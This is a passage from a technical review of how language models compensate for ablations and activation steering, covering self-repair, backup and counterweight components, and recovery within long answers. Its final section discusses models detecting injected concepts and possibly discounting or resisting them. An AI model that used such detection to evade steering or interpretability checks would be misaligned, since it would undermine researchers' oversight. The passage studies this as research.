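Some compensation is immediate. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced the hippocampal cells that had been active while mice were in a place they associated with cocaine. Other cells, previously quiet, became active instead, and the mice then lost their preference for the place. The replacement cells contributed to this result, so it does not show the effect of the silenced cells alone.

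### Self-repair in a single pass

A language model's weights do not change during a steering test, so the model cannot recover over hours as the finches did. Every ablation is as sudden as an injection of muscimol. Later layers may fail because their input has become unfamiliar, even if it still contains all the information they need.

Later layers can also compensate, because they compute their outputs from the altered residual stream. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a seven-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured the logit of the model's original top answer. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the resulting drop in that logit.

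Part of the repair came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from MLP layers, which process each token position separately. Some of these normally lower the score of the top answer, and they lowered it less once the earlier attention layer had stopped promoting it. Other researchers had suspected that models learn self-repair from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

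Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single attention heads from models of several families. They measured it as

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

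One cause of compensation is normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual-stream vector, and dividing by this smaller length amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the amplification is 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they warn that the figure is imprecise.

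Self-repair can also occur because some neurons counteract what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The 0.7 difference counts as self-repair, although no other component has started doing what the head did.

### Backups or counterweights

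*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes dormant backup components that become active when the main ones fail. Its main example is GPT-2 small completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help to supply "Mary". The model's margin for "Mary" over "John" is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate.

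Removing a completely dormant backup head from an intact model has no effect, so the head looks irrelevant. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much more each head mattered after the three main heads were removed. This measure ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed the main heads and held the top-ranked candidates at their usual outputs so they could not compensate, the margin fell sharply.

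Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are at work all along. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a signed dose λ, where +1 is the usual activation, −1 is the activation for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct verdict:

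E(λ) = a + γλ

Here a is the contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core neurons. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it supports the verdict less when the core neurons support it more. Of the 81 components, 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the core neurons, and 13 showed no reliable response. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common among other components.

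Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½, typically to within 9% of a component's range. The response levelled off beyond −1. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked, so normalisation's importance seems to depend on the task and the components removed.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because a counterweight can look like a dormant backup in an ordinary ablation. A counterweight with a = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 when the core signal is removed and 2 when the signal is reversed. The rise from 0 to 1 would look like a backup switching on. Only intermediate doses can distinguish the two. At +½, this counterweight contributes 0.5, while a backup with a sharp switch would contribute either nothing or its full amount. Ahmad and colleagues' results favour a gradual response in their models. On the GPT-2 name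 task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach also fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

### How an offset changes the curve

Counterweights matter for symmetric tests because they can make a vector look weaker without bending its curve. Suppose each unit of dose directly adds 1 to the log-odds of picking a task, and later layers offset 60% of the change. A dose of +2 then adds 2 directly, later layers subtract 1.2, and the experimenter measures a rise of 0.8:

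| Dose | Direct effect | Measured effect if later layers offset both signs | Measured effect if they offset only positive doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −0.8 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| +2 | +2 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

If later layers cancel 60% of the effect in both directions, the dose-response curve has a slope of 0.4 instead of 1. The curve is still straight, and reversing the intervention exactly reverses the effect, so tests of linearity and reversibility can't detect the compensation.

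If they offset only positive doses, for example through neurons that pass on only positive inputs, the negative dose looks 2.5 times as strong as the positive one. At a dose of 2, the odd part of the response is 1.4 and the even part is −0.6. An experimenter might mistake the even part for general damage. The baseline cannot explain the difference between positive and negative doses, because the response is already in log-odds. This kind of compensation is another possible reason positive doses hardly affected Gemma's choices between harmless tasks.

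Whether 0.4 or 1 is the right slope depends on when later layers counteract the value direction. If they always do, 0.4 correctly describes how much the model's choices depend on that direction. If they do so only because steering has produced an unnatural activation, 0.4 understates the direction's normal influence.

An experimenter can measure the offset by freezing later components, which means recording their outputs without steering and pasting those outputs into the steered run. But freezing all of them can mislead, because a vector added in a middle layer works partly through later components. Suppose a dose of +2 adds 0.2 to the log-odds directly and 1.8 through components that pass the signal on, while counterweights subtract 1.2. The total is 0.8. Freezing all later components leaves 0.2, so they appear to strengthen the effect, and the counterweights stay hidden. Freezing only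 the counterweights gives 2.0, which is higher than the original total by the 1.2 they subtract.

The same method could help explain why Gemma's choices hardly changed when Gilg and colleagues removed its preference direction. Suppose the direction supplies all 3 units of log-odds in favour of a task, and later layers restore 70% of the loss. The log-odds then fall only to 2.1, so the model still picks the task. If removing the direction changes the choice when the later components are frozen, self-repair was hiding the direction's role. If it doesn't, the model probably carries the preference in some other way.

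### Following a dose through the layers

Measuring the steered activation at every later layer can show where an effect fades. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that, after an injection, the difference from the unsteered activation shrinks exponentially along the injected direction, so later layers must write something that cancels part of the vector. The paper uses this shrinkage to help explain why injections at late layers fail to influence the output. The lack of later processing, which the paper also mentions, seems a better explanation, because a late injection passes through fewer layers that could weaken it.

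Some models correct small pushes more fully than large ones. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole passage. The experimenters steered the models' internal estimate of how far along the refinement was. After a push at layer 6, probes in the final layers gave almost the same reading as without steering, but pushing the estimate towards an extreme left a lasting difference. If a value direction behaved like this, its dose-response curve would be flat near zero and steeper further out. An experimenter might mistake the cancellation of small doses for a threshold in the value itself.

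The effect of steering can persist through later layers. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model at layer 16 and measured how closely its activations matched those for a target set of texts. The dose-response curve had a similar shape at layers 20 to 31, and the best dose stayed in a similar range.

An effect can also persist when its projection fades. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained at different layers improved reasoning about equally well, but the shift caused by an early vector soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. An experimenter who tracked only the projection onto those later vectors would have missed most of the shift. Experimenters therefore need to compare layer-by-layer measurements with the model's behaviour.

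### Recovery during a steered answer

A model can also compensate across tokens when it writes a long answer, because each new token depends on the text it has already written. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them with a sparse autoencoder feature for something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began writing about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The steering stayed on throughout, but a judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

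The researchers set each feature's dose so that first attempts scored about 30 on average. At that strength, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and 3.8% of all answers both restarted and improved. The four smaller models restarted and improved less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers restarted. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it would miss answers that drifted back to the subject without one.

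Recovery also depended on the dose. In a separate test that used the same ten doses for every feature, recovery was most common at a dose just below the usual strength, where it occurred in 1.0% of answers. Weaker doses gave the model little to correct, and stronger ones made the text repetitive.

To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering it. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, even when there is no added vector to detect. Steering also makes correction harder.

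The text also explains part of what happens after a restart. The researchers continued steering from different starting points and scored how relevant the continuation was:

| Text before the steered continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from changes inside the model. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random features to zero gave a rate of about 4.2%.

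These experiments steered models towards irrelevant topics, and McKenzie and colleagues leave steering towards values such as honesty for future work. Self-correction could still affect tests of values that score whole answers. If a model is less honest in its first paragraph and then corrects itself, the average score understates the initial effect. Scoring early and late tokens separately would reveal this. Tests that measure the first token of a choice avoid the problem, because the model has not yet written anything it could correct.

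Self-correction could also create a false asymmetry. Qwen, for example, backtracked more under negative doses of Jiang and colleagues' confidence vector. If this backtracking undid some of the vector's other effects, negative doses would look weaker than positive ones at the end of an answer, even if both were equally strong at the start.

### Reporting an injected concept

A model might also compensate because it detects the injection itself. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lindsey showing that models can sometimes detect when someone has altered their activations. If a model can recognise an added concept as out of place, it might discount that concept when it answers.

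A test of whether a model detects an injected thought needs both unsteered trials and steered trials with an unrelated question whose correct answer is "no". The second control is needed because a vector can make a model say "yes" without making it notice anything. Suppose a model says it detects an injected thought in 30% of steered trials and in none of the unsteered ones. If the same dose also makes it say "yes" 25% of the time when asked whether the Moon is made of cheese, only 5 of those 30 percentage points may reflect detection. Asking the model to name the concept is a stricter test, though a strong dose can make it mention the concept whatever the question.

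A model might detect an injected vector without being able to resist its effect. To test whether detection helps it resist, an experimenter could measure the dose-response curve for choices between two tasks, with and without an instruction to ignore any injected thought. If the model can use what it detects to resist the value vector, the instruction should make the slope for that vector shallower and leave the unsteered choices unchanged.
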